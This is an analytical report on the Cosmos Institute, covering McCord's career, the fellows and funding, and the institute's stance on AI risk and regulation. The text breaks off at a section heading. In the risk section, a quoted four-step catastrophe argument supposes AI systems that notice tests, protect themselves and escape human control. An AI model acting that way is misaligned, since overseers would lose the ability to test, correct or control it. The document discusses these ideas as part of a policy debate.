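# The Cosmos Institute: its founder, its fellows and its philosophy of AI

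## Who founded the Cosmos Institute and who belongs to it

The Cosmos Institute is a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, that pays for research, fellowships, small grants and seminars on artificial intelligence (AI) and philosophy. Brendan McCord, a technology entrepreneur who had worked on AI at the US Defense Department, founded and chairs it. The institute opened to the public in September 2024. Its programmes reflect a worry that people who rely on AI systems for answers and decisions may lose the habit of thinking and choosing for themselves. The institute wants to train what it calls "philosopher-builders", people who build technology and also reason carefully about what the technology is for.

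In its launch post, the Cosmos Institute set out three principles, each tied to a philosopher. Truth-seeking, called "reason" in the post and drawn from John Stuart Mill, is open inquiry in which people contest claims and correct errors. Decentralization, drawn from Alexis de Tocqueville's writing on voluntary associations in America, means leaving power, knowledge and experimentation with many people and groups instead of one planner. Autonomy, which the institute links to Aristotle, means governing oneself by one's own judgment. It requires freedom from outside control and the use of one's ability to think and decide. These principles are politically closest to classical liberalism, which prioritizes individual liberty, limited government, free exchange and open debate.

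McCord had tried out the outlook in an essay earlier in 2024, rejecting both "existential pessimism", his label for the fear that AI could end humanity, and accelerationism, the view that technology should advance as fast as possible. When the Cosmos Institute posted its launch text on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who hold that fear, commenters complained that the essay had skipped their arguments. The institute launched publicly on 4 September, and Wiggers (2024) reported it that day for the technology site TechCrunch in *The Cosmos Institute, whose founding fellows include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark*.

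The institute started with four programmes. It funded a new laboratory at Oxford, the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab). It offered the Cosmos Fellowship to people skilled in both AI and philosophy. It made small, fast grants through Cosmos Ventures, now Cosmos Grants, which was modelled on the economist Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures. Its education programme consisted of seminars, reading groups and public debates, including one between McCord and the MIT professor Bernhardt Trout on whether AI will make people happier.

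The institute's stated mission has changed slightly since then. In 2024 the institute spoke mostly of technologists and of embedding philosophical ideas in software. By August 2026 its home page, *AI is remaking the institutions of a free society*, presented Benjamin Franklin as the model, citing his subscription library, network of printers and club for mutual improvement. There the institute promised to back founders and researchers who build similar institutions. It says its grants still go mostly to AI software, so the change may be more in rhetoric than in spending.

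### McCord's career

McCord earned an engineering degree at MIT and an MBA at Harvard, and served as a US Navy officer on fast attack submarines, spending more than 600 days under water. According to *Brendan McCord*, a biography by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), he also invested in young technology companies at the venture firm Lux Capital and led a team of deep learning researchers at a startup whose backers included Bill Gates and In-Q-Tel, the US intelligence community's venture fund.

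In 2019 he gave the fullest account of his government years on the podcast Eye on AI. A speech by Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, persuaded him to join the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley, as head of machine learning. There he built large datasets and applied a program for solving games with hidden information to a military planning problem. He also helped to manage Google's part of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that used algorithms to analyse drone footage. He then worked on the department's first AI strategy and on a new body, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was meant to move AI from research into use across the armed forces. He left the department in early 2019 and then, as a special government employee, advised the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up.

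Biographies of McCord differ on how large a part he played. Brookings calls him "an author" of the strategy and "founder" of the Joint AI Center. The Mercatus Center's *Brendan McCord* calls him "author", with no article, and "principal founder" of the department's first applied AI organization. A 2019 company press release calls him the strategy's "architect". When the host of Eye on AI asked what "architect" meant, McCord answered in the plural ("we created a strategy") and described the strategy's contents. The centre's first director was an Air Force general, Jack Shanahan. McCord's own account fits the description of him as "an author" of the strategy and one of the people who set up the centre. The grander descriptions come from the kind of biography that subjects usually supply themselves, and none come from the Defense Department.

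In the same interview, McCord praised an approach in which decentralized projects grow on a common foundation, which is close to what the institute now teaches. But he also wanted a bold national plan for AI, with about a billion dollars a year to encourage companies to train workers, a government credit for computing power, and public purchasing that would create a market for safe and ethical systems. Five years later, the institute's launch post listed "top-down approaches" to AI governance among the threats to individual freedom. A person can consistently favour subsidies and distrust regulation, but in 2019 McCord had a good deal more confidence in what the federal government could do.

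His biographies agree that he then founded two AI startups that sold for $400 million, but they do not name the companies. The likeliest candidates are in insurance. After the Pentagon, McCord ran Tulco Labs, the AI laboratory of the investor Thomas Tull's holding company, Tulco. According to a press release on Insurance-Canada.ca, *Joint venture combines leading artificial intelligence engineering and industry’s fastest-growing insurance broker* (2019), he also ran Altway Insurance, an online brokerage that Tulco and the insurance broker Acrisure owned equally. In July 2020 Acrisure (2020) announced that it was buying Tulco's whole insurance practice and that McCord would become president of its new technology group. Bloomberg put the deal's value at $400 million, a figure that Insurance Journal's *Insurance Broker Acrisure Acquires Tulco’s Artificial Intelligence Insurance Business* (2020)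 repeats.

The sum and the date match, so Altway and Tulco's AI business are probably the two startups. If they are, the $400 million is an estimate of what a holding company's insurance business was worth. Tulco, the seller, took payment in Acrisure shares rather than cash, and Acrisure already owned half of Altway. The figure therefore doesn't show how much McCord himself earned or could later give away.

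By 2024 he had turned to philosophy. He was a visiting fellow at St Catherine's College, Oxford, and became the first entrepreneur in residence at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He now sits on Mercatus's board. Cowen, whose grants programme the institute copied, is Mercatus's faculty director.

### The Oxford lab and the McCord chair

The institute's largest visible commitment is its support for a lab at the University of Oxford. In *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab*, the university announced the lab and the appointment of Philipp Koralus, a philosopher who studies human reasoning, as its head and as the first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI. The lab belongs to the Institute for Ethics in AI, in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its stated purpose is to create a "philosophy-to-code pipeline", in which philosophers and engineers turn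 ideas such as autonomy into open-source software. The Cosmos Institute often compares this to the way the American founders turned philosophy into law.

Neither Oxford nor the institute said how much the gift was when announcing it, and it is unclear whose money it was. *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford*, a report on Daily Nous, the main news site for academic philosophers, names the institute as the lab's funder. In Oxford's announcement, McCord mentioned "our founding support" together with the endowment of the professorship. In an interview that the University of Oxford (2025) published a year later, the host thanked McCord for his own support. The professorship bears his surname, which suggests that he paid for at least some of the gift.

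McCord and Koralus also teach an Oxford seminar together on philosophy, AI and innovation. For the summer term of 2025, the HAI Lab (2025) advertised a first session on truth-seeking AI, led by the two men, and a closing clinic to help participants apply for summer project grants. Cosmos Ventures had set aside money for those participants. Donors often fund university posts, but it is less usual for a donor to teach alongside the professor whose chair he endowed, in a course that ends with students applying to his charity for money.

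### Three kinds of fellow

"Cosmos fellow" can mean three quite different things, and the prestige of one easily rubs off on another.

Founding Fellows are early public backers and advisers. The institute gives this title to Cowen, the AI researcher Ivan Vendrov and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They gave the new organisation credibility at its launch, but the title does not mean that they do research for it.

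The institute pays Cosmos Fellows for up to about a year of work. The first four, named at the launch, were Carina Peng, a machine learning engineer at Apple; Whitney Deng, a software engineer at LinkedIn; Ryan Othniel Kearns, a data scientist studying at Oxford; and Vincent Wang-Maścianica, a research scientist at the quantum computing company Quantinuum. In August 2026 its *Research & Fellowships* page listed one current fellow, Tianyi Alex Qiu, a safety researcher who had worked at Anthropic and is building tools to help AI models find contradictions in their own reasoning.

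Senior Research Fellows are established people chosen by an anonymous committee, without applications. According to Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Senior Research Fellowship*, the award lasts from two to seven years and is paid in instalments. The institute requires no particular output and makes no evaluation during the term; a fellow has only to hold one event a year and pledge to pursue the work in good faith. The first two fellows, both from 2025, were Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, who had by then moved to the HAI Lab. Koralus holds a chair in McCord's name, directs a lab that the institute funds and has a personal award from the institute as well. Although the lack of required outputs protects him from day-to-day pressure, he is not a disinterested judge of how well the institute's ideas are doing.

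In June 2026, the institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* named eight more people as the core of a group that will study autonomy, truth-seeking and decentralization.

| Senior Research Fellow (June 2026) | Main post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Séb Krier | Google DeepMind | Governance of frontier AI |
| Julia Haas | Google DeepMind | Philosophy and cognitive science of valuing |
| Houda Nait El Barj | OpenAI | AI systems that adapt to people over time |
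| Matthew Botvinick | Anthropic | AI and the rule of law |
| Ben Bariach | Microsoft | Frontier safety and alignment |
| Seth Lazar | Johns Hopkins and Australian National University | Political philosophy of AI |
| Harvey Lederman | University of Texas at Austin | Decision theory, philosophy of AI |
| Andrew Hall | Stanford | Political economy, AI and governance |

Five of the eight work for companies that build frontier models. Of the three academics, Hall spent eight years advising Meta and now advises the crypto research team of the venture firm a16z. The institute presents these positions as central to its purpose, because its fellows can connect philosophical questions to technical choices inside the laboratories. A philosopher at Google DeepMind does have a better chance of changing a model than one who writes about it from outside. But the institute also argues that AI systems and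 their governance tend to concentrate power, and the companies in the table hold much of that power. A fellow paid by one of them is badly placed to say so bluntly. Google DeepMind is also a partner in the institute's seminars.

It is unclear whether the eight are paid. The page that sets out the payments lists only Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, and the June announcement does not mention pay. For an employee of OpenAI or Microsoft, the title could be purely honorary or come with some payment.

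The institute has also not named a head of the research group, and the announcement introduces only its members. McCord and Harry Law are the only people listed under the institute's own name on the roster, which mixes staff with collaborators. Law's author page at *Works in Progress* magazine describes him as the institute's "principal researcher", and the University of Cambridge lists him as a doctoral student in the history of AI who was also a researcher at Google DeepMind. He seems the most likely person to run the group from day to day, but his job title does not establish that, and the institute has not called him its leader.

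### Money and the investment arm

The institute describes itself as a 501(c)(3), an American charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from tax. Its donation page on the giving site Every.org, *Cosmos Institute*, classes it as a public charity and gives its tax number as 93-3752918. The page also lists it as "hosted at Edward Charles Foundation", a separate organisation that handles money and paperwork for charitable projects. It is unclear whether gifts go to the institute directly or through the foundation, and therefore whose accounts would show them.

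Those accounts would answer most of the questions here. A sizeable US public charity files a yearly return, Form 990, which lists its income, its officers' pay and its grants to organisations. A return under the institute's number is not easy to find, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. The institute's pages on its people and programmes do not list a budget or donors. So an outsider cannot tell whether the institute depends on McCord, a few wealthy friends or a broader base, which is awkward for an organisation that advocates dispersed power.

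In *Introducing Cosmos*, founding member Johnathan Bi described two organizations: a charity, the Cosmos Institute, which does the teaching, fellowships and grants, and a for-profit company, Cosmos Holdings, which would "incubate and invest in philosophically-driven startups and founders". He was hiring for both, and he invited founders who were raising money to write to him at the company's address. He did not list any investments or say who owns the company or whether the charity has a share in it. The institute's home page did not mention Cosmos Holdings in August 2026, so the company may have shrunk, changed its name or stayed private.

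American law lets a charity work alongside a company as long as the charity's money does not enrich insiders. Even when a charity follows that rule, people who see applications for small grants to promising prototypes get an early look at possible investments and learn things that other investors do not. Zoe Weinberg, who helped start the grants programme and co-leads it, also runs a venture fund, ex/ante, which invests in technology for human agency and user control, much the same field as the grants. She and the institute are open about this, and a funder who knows the field may well choose better. A published rule on when the charity's staff and advisers may invest in its grantees would settle most of the concern, but the institute's pages on its grants and people do not contain one.

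## The institute's position on AI risk

McCord set out his view of AI risk in the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism* (2024), published some months before the institute opened. He had spent two years reading philosophy at night, and a few helpers, led by the future fellow Wang-Maścianica, had mapped the schools of thought that influence people who build AI. He concluded that two moods dominate, fear and unlimited hope, and that neither comes with a positive account of what technology is for.

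### The schools in the 2024 essay

McCord divides the pessimists into three schools. One is rationalism, by which he means the community that formed in the 2000s around the blogs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. Its members try to reason better, often by assigning probabilities to their beliefs and revising them as evidence arrives. McCord finds this "very myopic" compared with what Plato, Aristotle or Kant meant by reason. He adds that the passions this approach leaves out return as extreme hope and despair, including the hope of escaping death altogether.

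Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously, so that preventing human extinction is among the most important things anyone can do. McCord's account of it draws mainly on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A very capable machine might therefore pursue a goal as pointless as making paper clips, and destroy humanity to make more of them. McCord complains that longtermists focus so much on the extreme case that they overlook loneliness, propaganda and the end of white-collar jobs. He also dislikes the single world authority that he says Bostrom offers as a remedy, because he thinks people under it would be comfortable and have no use for their freedom.

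Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. McCord treats it as a strict consequentialism, in which only results count and distance in space or time makes no moral difference. He objects that it adds up goods that most people consider different in kind, such as love of family, courage in war and religious devotion. He also asks why the amount of suffering should matter if nearness doesn't. That question is weak because, as a reader answered under the essay on the Cosmos Institute blog, more suffering is plainly worse, whereas nearness doesn't change the pain itself.

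The opposing position is accelerationism, often shortened to "e/acc". McCord shares its supporters' gratitude for science and markets, and he sees two strands in the movement. In the first, AI is a tool for satisfying human wants, so somebody still has to decide which wants it should serve. In the second, AI is the next stage of evolution, and humans may have to give way to it. McCord objects that the second strand abandons the dignity of the individual, on which classical liberals such as Locke based their case for limited government. He also thinks the movement's combative style encourages contempt for argument.

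McCord measures the pessimists' influence in money. He first put their "total economic activity" at $883 million over ten years, then raised the figure to about $1.5 billion after learning of unreported gifts. That is roughly $150 million a year, which is a lot for a school of philosophy but very little compared with what AI companies spend on building models. The figure makes it plausible that pessimists lead AI philanthropy, but it is poor evidence that they lead the industry.

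### A tiny probability and an infinite loss

McCord's sharpest charge is that when effective altruists turn to AI, they multiply a tiny probability of doom by an infinite loss, get an infinite result, and let it override everything else. Such reasoning would be bad. If the loss is infinite, a chance of one in ten and a chance of one in a trillion have the same expected loss, so the calculation is no help in distinguishing a serious danger from a silly one.

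RobertM, a commenter on the Cosmos Institute's launch post on LessWrong, replied that no serious person working on AI risk argues this way. He said he had not met anyone in the field who put the chance of extinction below 1%, and that most put it somewhere between 5% and 99.5%. He wrote that they base those figures on specific beliefs about how capable future systems will be and what they will be motivated to do. People who choose to work on a danger tend to think it is large, so RobertM's acquaintances are not a fair sample. But a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) also judged that extinction or complete disempowerment "could be more likely than not". That estimate may be far too gloomy, but it is not a tiny probability.

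If the risk is 10%, the expected loss among the about 8 billion people now alive is 0.10 × 8 billion, or 800 million deaths. This calculation excludes future people and uses no infinities. Work that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation. If the decade of spending that McCord puts at $1.5 billion had lowered the risk by only one hundredth of a percentage point, it would have saved 0.0001 × 8 billion, or 800,000 lives in expectation, at under $1,900 each. A critic could still deny that the risk is anywhere near 10%, or that the money lowered it at all, but McCord makes neither argument.

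To do so he would have to find the fault in an actual argument. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, a post discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a convenient example:

1. Companies and armies have strong reasons to build AI systems that pursue goals and make plans.
2. Developers grow these systems through training instead of specifying their behaviour, so nobody can easily check what goals they have.
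3. Methods for controlling them become less reliable as the systems get better at noticing tests, protecting themselves and meeting new situations.
4. Superhuman agents whose goals differ even slightly from ours could then remake the world in ways that are fatal to us, without malice or consciousness.

A sceptic could dispute any of these claims, though the argument depends most on the third and fourth. McCord mentions Bostrom's paper clips but disputes none of the claims. His general reason for doubt is that human reason is too limited to foresee technology's long-run effects. RobertM answered that McCord can't really believe this, since he expects his own path to turn out better than the others. I would add that, even if McCord does believe it, a person who cannot foresee what AI will do has no grounds for confidence that it will be safe.

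A second commenter asked McCord to explain where specific arguments by safety researchers go wrong. McCord thanked a friendlier commenter, but the thread shows no reply from him to either critic. On the institute's own blog, another reader told him he had failed an "ideological Turing test", meaning that he could not describe his opponents' view in terms they would accept. McCord had set himself the same standard in the essay, where he wrote that reason must first state the parties' positions "as they understand themselves".

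He has better support on tone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people worried about AI became the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion and demanding extreme action without the evidence for it. Amodei runs Anthropic and takes the danger seriously, so he has no interest in mocking it.

Harry Law, the institute's principal researcher, made a more careful case in the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* in February 2026. He criticises "P(doom)", the probability that a person gives to AI wiping out humanity. Law cites estimates from zero (the investor Marc Andreessen) to nearly 100% (Yudkowsky), with 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a mean of about 14% among surveyed researchers. Hospital data can correct an epidemiologist's estimate of a death rate, Law argues, but extinction happens at most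 once and belongs to no agreed class of similar events, so someone who says 30% will never learn that the number was wrong. He does not conclude that the danger is small. He wants researchers to test narrower claims, such as whether a given kind of training produces deceptive models, and he wants funders to diversify and favour cheap, reversible measures.

But evidence can bear on an event that has no precedent. A commenter on *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong post on the same theme, imagined people who know physics but have never seen a giant object hit a planet. They could still work out a good deal about what would happen. Law also goes too far when he calls a range from 0% to 99% about as useful as no number. By the arithmetic above, 1%, 14% and 50% all justify serious spending on prevention, so a funder doesn't need to settle which is right. His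 doubts do matter for sacrifices that only some of these estimates would justify. A long halt to AI development, for example, might be justified at 50% but a mistake at 1%.

### Designed order and evolved order

McCord worries first about other dangers, namely less freedom, lower expectations of human excellence, and the loss of meaning and ordinary purpose. He takes another fear from Tocqueville, who thought that people in democracies stop deferring to an upper class and defer instead to impersonal forces. A personal AI that seems neutral and gives everyone much the same answers could make opinion uniform and weaken independent judgment. All these harms could come from obedient systems that work properly and that people enjoy using, so a safety test for disobedience would miss them.

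McCord's remedy relies on a distinction between two kinds of order, *taxis* and *kosmos*, Greek terms that the economist Friedrich Hayek also used. *Taxis* is order that somebody designs, as a general arranges an army, while *kosmos* grows out of many people's separate actions, as a language does. McCord distrusts *taxis* on the scale of a whole society because much of what people know is scattered among them and no planner can gather it. He therefore prefers gradual, local reforms to central redesign. In a question-and-answer session that the Cosmos Institute posted in 2026, he added that decentralization lets people try things, get them wrong and leave, which keeps mistakes "from becoming total".

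That reasoning holds for mistakes a society can survive. Suppose ten developers work independently, and each has a 1% chance of releasing a system that permanently escapes human control. The chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. More independent experiments help a society learn if errors stay local, but they also increase the danger if a single error can be fatal. McCord's preference for *kosmos* assumes that errors with AI will stay local, which many safety researchers deny.

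Like his opponents, McCord fears an irreversible disaster, but a different one. In *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?* (The Spectator Australia, 2025), he warned that AI built for control could constrain human potential for centuries, compared with seventy years under the Soviet system. An authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere could abuse its power, and nobody outside it could correct it. The dispute is therefore partly about which permanent error is more likely, and McCord has not tried to estimate the likelihood of either.

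### Pauses and regulation

In its launch post, the institute called a pause in AI development unwise and "impossible in an open society", and asked readers to imagine a pause before Darwin or Einstein. The comparison is poor because nobody had offered reasons to think that the theory of evolution might kill everyone, and people who want to pause AI want to stop one kind of engineering. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and leave today's safe applications in use. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

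"Impossible" is also too strong. Open societies already forbid or license nerve agents, human cloning and new drugs. AI is harder to restrain because rival states would have to hold back together, and advocates of restraint know this. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* defends restraint in principle but treats its feasibility and desirability in practice as hard questions, especially between countries. In October 2025 the institute's blog, *Cosmos Institute*, published an essay by Luke Drago that argues against technological determinism and claims that "differential tech development", choosing which technologies to advance first, is achievable. If societies can do that, they can presumably delay one technology for a while.

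In The Spectator Australia in February 2025, McCord made a stronger objection, that pauses would "forfeit progress while inviting tyranny". *AI*, his paper for the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship that same month, lists the measures he attributes to pessimists, from pauses and transnational control to the bombing of data centres. A worldwide ban would need inspectors with wide powers over computing and research, and such powers tend to outlast their purpose. That danger is real, but it is much greater with a permanent global regime than with a short pause by a few companies.

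Delay also leads to deaths if AI would have prevented them, and these can be weighed against the risk of extinction using finite numbers. About 60 million people die each year. On the most extreme assumption in McCord's favour, that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, a one-year pause would therefore lose 60 million lives. The pause would be worth having if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which would save 80 million lives in expectation, but a mistake if it lowered the risk by half a point, which would save 40 million. So a person can accept that the risk is large and still oppose a particular pause, and McCord could have argued this way without mentioning infinity.

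McCord's later remarks are milder about the danger but just as firm about the state. By 2025 he had added regulators and techno-authoritarians to his original pair of opponents, and he discussed all four with the investor Joe Lonsdale on the podcast episode *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*. When existential risk came up near the end of *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025), he called both poles "very reductionist" about what it means to be human, granted that high stakes call for careful thought, and complained that human flourishing attracts far less philanthropy than existential risk.

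In the 2026 session a reader asked whether superintelligent AI would be safe. McCord answered that nobody should take this for granted. He would trust very capable systems only if they remain corrigible (people can still correct them) and operate within institutions that preserve human judgment. Many of the people he criticised in 2024 would agree. Their concern is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee these conditions, and McCord does not say what should happen if a company goes ahead without that guarantee.

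When another reader hoped for a left–right coalition behind "sensible regulation", McCord replied that regulation is the wrong default. He called the EU's AI Act a "doctor-induced illness" that protects large companies from smaller rivals while doing "essentially nothing" about the risks, but gave no evidence for the second claim. He also opposes a single global regime for AI, and wants people to put their effort into what they build, fund and teach. Those are sensible ways to change a culture, but they give nobody the power to stop a reckless developer. McCord said in the same session that he would take it seriously if someone showed him that decentralization does worse in a domain he cares about, and catastrophic risk looks like the obvious domain to try.

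### Snell's objection and McCord's Aristotle

R. J. Snell criticized the essay from the other side in *Ethics Won’t Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). He likes the idea of a third way and wants philosophy to guide technology, but he objects to McCord's picture of reason as an "umpire" among competing views. Snell argues that such reason can check whether an argument is consistent and find means to a given end, but it cannot determine which ends are good. An umpire who understood only the physics of a moving ball would be useless, because he has to know what the game is for. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, Snell traces the fault to the Enlightenment, whose thinkers dropped the idea that human life has a proper end and then had nothing to derive morality from. He argues that reading great books can't replace that idea, because the books contradict one another. He thinks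 McCord needs a definite account of the human good and recommends the Aristotelian tradition.

McCord was already using Aristotle in the institute's launch post, which ties autonomy to the self-mastery, deliberation and courage that people need to "align our actions with our highest capacities". This implies that some capacities are higher than others and that a good life exercises them, which is a recognisably Aristotelian claim about the human good. Snell was reviewing the earlier essay, where McCord says much less about this, so his criticism fits that essay better than the institute.

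McCord borrows Aristotle's interest in developed capacities but leaves out most of what Aristotle thought they were for. Aristotle also expected laws to make citizens good, which McCord would call paternalism. When a reader pressed him in 2026 on why anyone should share the institute's values, he conceded that they are "substantive commitments" and then defended them as conditions for having any morality at all. He argued that people must be able to endorse a creed before it can be their own, so even a utilitarian or a religious believer depends on autonomy. He was not answering Snell, but this is the nearest thing to an answer. It gives designers a reason to protect people's capacity to choose, but it doesn't help them judge which choices are worth making, which Snell thought was the central question.

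Snell admits that the Aristotelian tradition behind his solution is one among several and that many people will find it false or outdated. A company that built it into a system used by hundreds of millions of people would be imposing it on most of them. McCord's account assumes less, so more people can accept it, and I suspect that is much of its appeal to technologists.

### Where the fellows stand

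Fellows do not speak for the institute, and they do not have to agree with McCord's essay to become fellows. Their own writing shows how widely their views differ.

Cowen's view of AI risk is the closest to McCord's and in some ways bolder. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argued that nobody can predict where such a large change will lead and that extinction is one distant possibility among many. He thought societies should go ahead with AI, partly because China would not hold back.

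Clark is more frightened of AI than McCord is. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an October 2025 essay, he compared AI systems to mysterious creatures instead of predictable machines and said that he was deeply afraid as well as optimistic. McCord's 2025 paper cites his different but compatible warning that committed safety advocates may come to favour authoritarian or even violent measures. In June 2026 Clark's company, Anthropic, took a position that McCord has not, though it was not a personal statement by Clark. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI, because AI systems that improve themselves might be nearer than many people think.

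Lazar came to the subject as a critic of the extinction debate. In 2023 he, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan answered a public statement on extinction risk with the essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They worried more about people using AI to gather power, and they wanted institutions that would deal with present harms and so be ready for later ones. Their position leaves more room for public authority than McCord's does. But the essay is three years old, and models have improved so much since then that it may no longer reflect Lazar's views. Bariach works on frontier safety at Microsoft, a job that makes sense only if dangerous capabilities are worth looking for, but this doesn't show what he thinks of a pause.

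Krier comes closest to joining the two halves of the argument. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which he published with colleagues at Google DeepMind in December 2025, considers the possibility that human-level general ability will first appear in a group of limited agents that trade skills with one another, rather than in a single powerful system. It proposes making such a group safe by having the agents trade in markets backed by audits, reputations and human oversight. McCord, who recommended another of Krier's essays in 2026, would recognise the *kosmos* in this, although somebody has to design the markets and enforce the audits.

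## Autonomy, truth-seeking and decentralization

McCord bases his alternative to pessimism and accelerationism on the institute's three principles, each paired with a fear about AI and a task for the people who build it.

### The principles and their sources

The Cosmos Institute's launch post described two threats to autonomy: top-down governance, which McCord distrusts, and convenience, which can tempt people to stop thinking and deciding for themselves. The post cites Aristotle, but the worry about convenience is closer to Kant and Tocqueville. *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar*, Kim's account of a seminar that McCord led, lists these two as the core readings on autonomy. Kant thought most people find it convenient to let others think for them. Tocqueville imagined a mild despotism that manages citizens' lives so gently that they lose the use of their will. In 2024 the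 institute asked builders only to protect and strengthen autonomy, and it hinted at a secret project for doing so.

The institute takes its idea of truth-seeking from Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that nobody should silence others, because nobody is infallible, and that even a true belief becomes "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it. The institute fears that AI will become an "autocomplete for life", which gives people easy answers and narrows what they think to ask. It wants builders to make tools that prompt people to inquire, especially in education, medicine and public debate. Only part of Mill's argument applies to AI. He was mainly attacking censorship, and a chatbot doesn't censor anyone by giving a correct answer. But his point about dead dogma does apply, because a person who has only been told an answer may not know why it is right.

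The institute follows Tocqueville on decentralization. It fears that AI will concentrate power and isolate people in what Clark calls a "hall-of-mirrors culture", and it asks for tools that help people find one another and organise. The core reading at the Aspen seminar, however, was Hayek, on knowledge that no planner can gather. Tocqueville cared about what people become by working together, and a system could gather everyone's scattered knowledge, as Hayek wanted, without people working together at all.

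### Koralus's argument

*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives the fullest argument for all three principles. Institute grants to Oxford supported the work, and Koralus takes the phrase "autocomplete for life" from McCord, so the paper develops the institute's view rather than testing it independently.

He starts with a dilemma. Modern life gives people more choices than they can think through, and AI will add more. People who refuse its help will fall behind those who accept it, and so lose agency, the ability to pursue their goals effectively. People who accept help from a system that steers them will get more done but lose autonomy, because the priorities that decide where they end up will no longer be their own.

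One might hope to escape by having AI steer people gently towards what is good for them. Koralus therefore turns to the "nudge", an idea that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular. A nudge changes what people tend to do without taking away any option. An employer with a pension plan, for example, has three ways to write the form:

- **Opt-out:** employees join the plan unless they decline.
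- **Opt-in:** employees stay outside the plan unless they ask to join.
- **Forced choice:** employees must answer before they can go on.

Opt-out and opt-in forms are both nudges, since many people never get round to changing the default. A forced choice has no default but is slightly coercive, and the order or wording of its options may still push people toward one of them. Sunstein concludes that nudges are inevitable and that objecting to them in general is pointless. The test for a particular nudge is whether it has a legitimate aim and is open and free of manipulation.

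Koralus replies that Sunstein stretches the word "nudge". He argues that an arrangement nobody designed is not a nudge in the sense that matters for policy. He compares this to old cities, many of which grew without a planner, so that calling their layout "urban planning" explains nothing. Sunstein also doubts that acting and failing to act really differ. Koralus answers that a liberal government needs that distinction, because it must leave people free to do many things that it may not do itself. He adds that effects of wording are harder to find than popular books suggest, and that some fade with experience. He grants that some defaults are unavoidable, because nobody has time to consider everything.

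This reply works well for governments but less well for AI. A city can grow without a planner, but a company trains an AI assistant, and its staff decide whether it will ask, answer or recommend. Once they know how the assistant affects people, even leaving it unchanged is a decision. Koralus also cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. If nudges are that weak, he needs separate evidence that AI will make them powerful.

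Koralus's next premise is that markets and science work because many people try things, see what happens and adjust, and that this ability to adjust matters more in the long run than any one good result. He again uses pensions as an example. When employers commonly promised a pension based on final salary, employees could sensibly accept it without thinking about it, but the same habit served them badly after pension reforms. Enrolling everyone in an index fund, which holds shares across the whole market, may help most people today but gives them another reason not to examine their pensions. As one way this could go wrong, Koralus mentions that privately owned AI companies might capture so much of the economy that funds of listed shares suffer.

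One AI system could steer people in almost every decision, and a mistake in its model of the world would affect all of them. Personalizing the nudges makes this worse. If one person sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about, and a general notice that the assistant "may contain nudges" would be as useless as a cookie banner. Advertisers would also learn to exploit the system's criteria, as some firms already try to do with ChatGPT.

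Defaults save attention as well as dulling it, and this is the weak point in Koralus's argument. An employee who never studies pensions may use the time to learn something more valuable, and his first premise is that people have too much to think about. Whether AI defaults reduce learning overall is an empirical question that his history and analogies cannot settle.

His solution is to model AI on Socrates. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is a true belief with a good justification. A philosopher asks whether a person knows the time if they look at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. Most people say no and revise their definition, and the new view is their own even though the question came from somebody else. Koralus says a judgment is in "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning, when it would stay the same if the person took on any of an appropriate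 range of further questions. An "inquiry complex" is the set of questions that a community of truth-seekers expects a judgment on some subject to survive. A good philosophy tutor makes a student face those questions but doesn't insist on an answer.

An assistant built on this model would need eight features:

1. It helps users to reach judgments that would survive further questions, with as little mental effort as possible.
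2. It uses inquiry complexes suited to the user and to the communities the user wants to join.
3. It keeps a person's deliberations private, to an even higher standard than free speech requires.
4. It resists tampering, so that users can trust what it tells them.
5. Users own and control it, and no company or government can alter it or cut it off.
6. It learns from users and from other AI systems only in ways that users authorise.
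7. It competes in a marketplace of agents and inquiry complexes.
8. It has separate parts, so that users can adopt a better component without giving up the rest.

Engineers already know a good deal about privacy, security and modular software. Only the first feature is new, and it is the hardest to build. Koralus (2026), in *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI*, observed that engineers do not build today's language models on logic and probability theory. A theory of human reasoning may be just as hard to build into the code.

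### An assistant that helps someone choose a job

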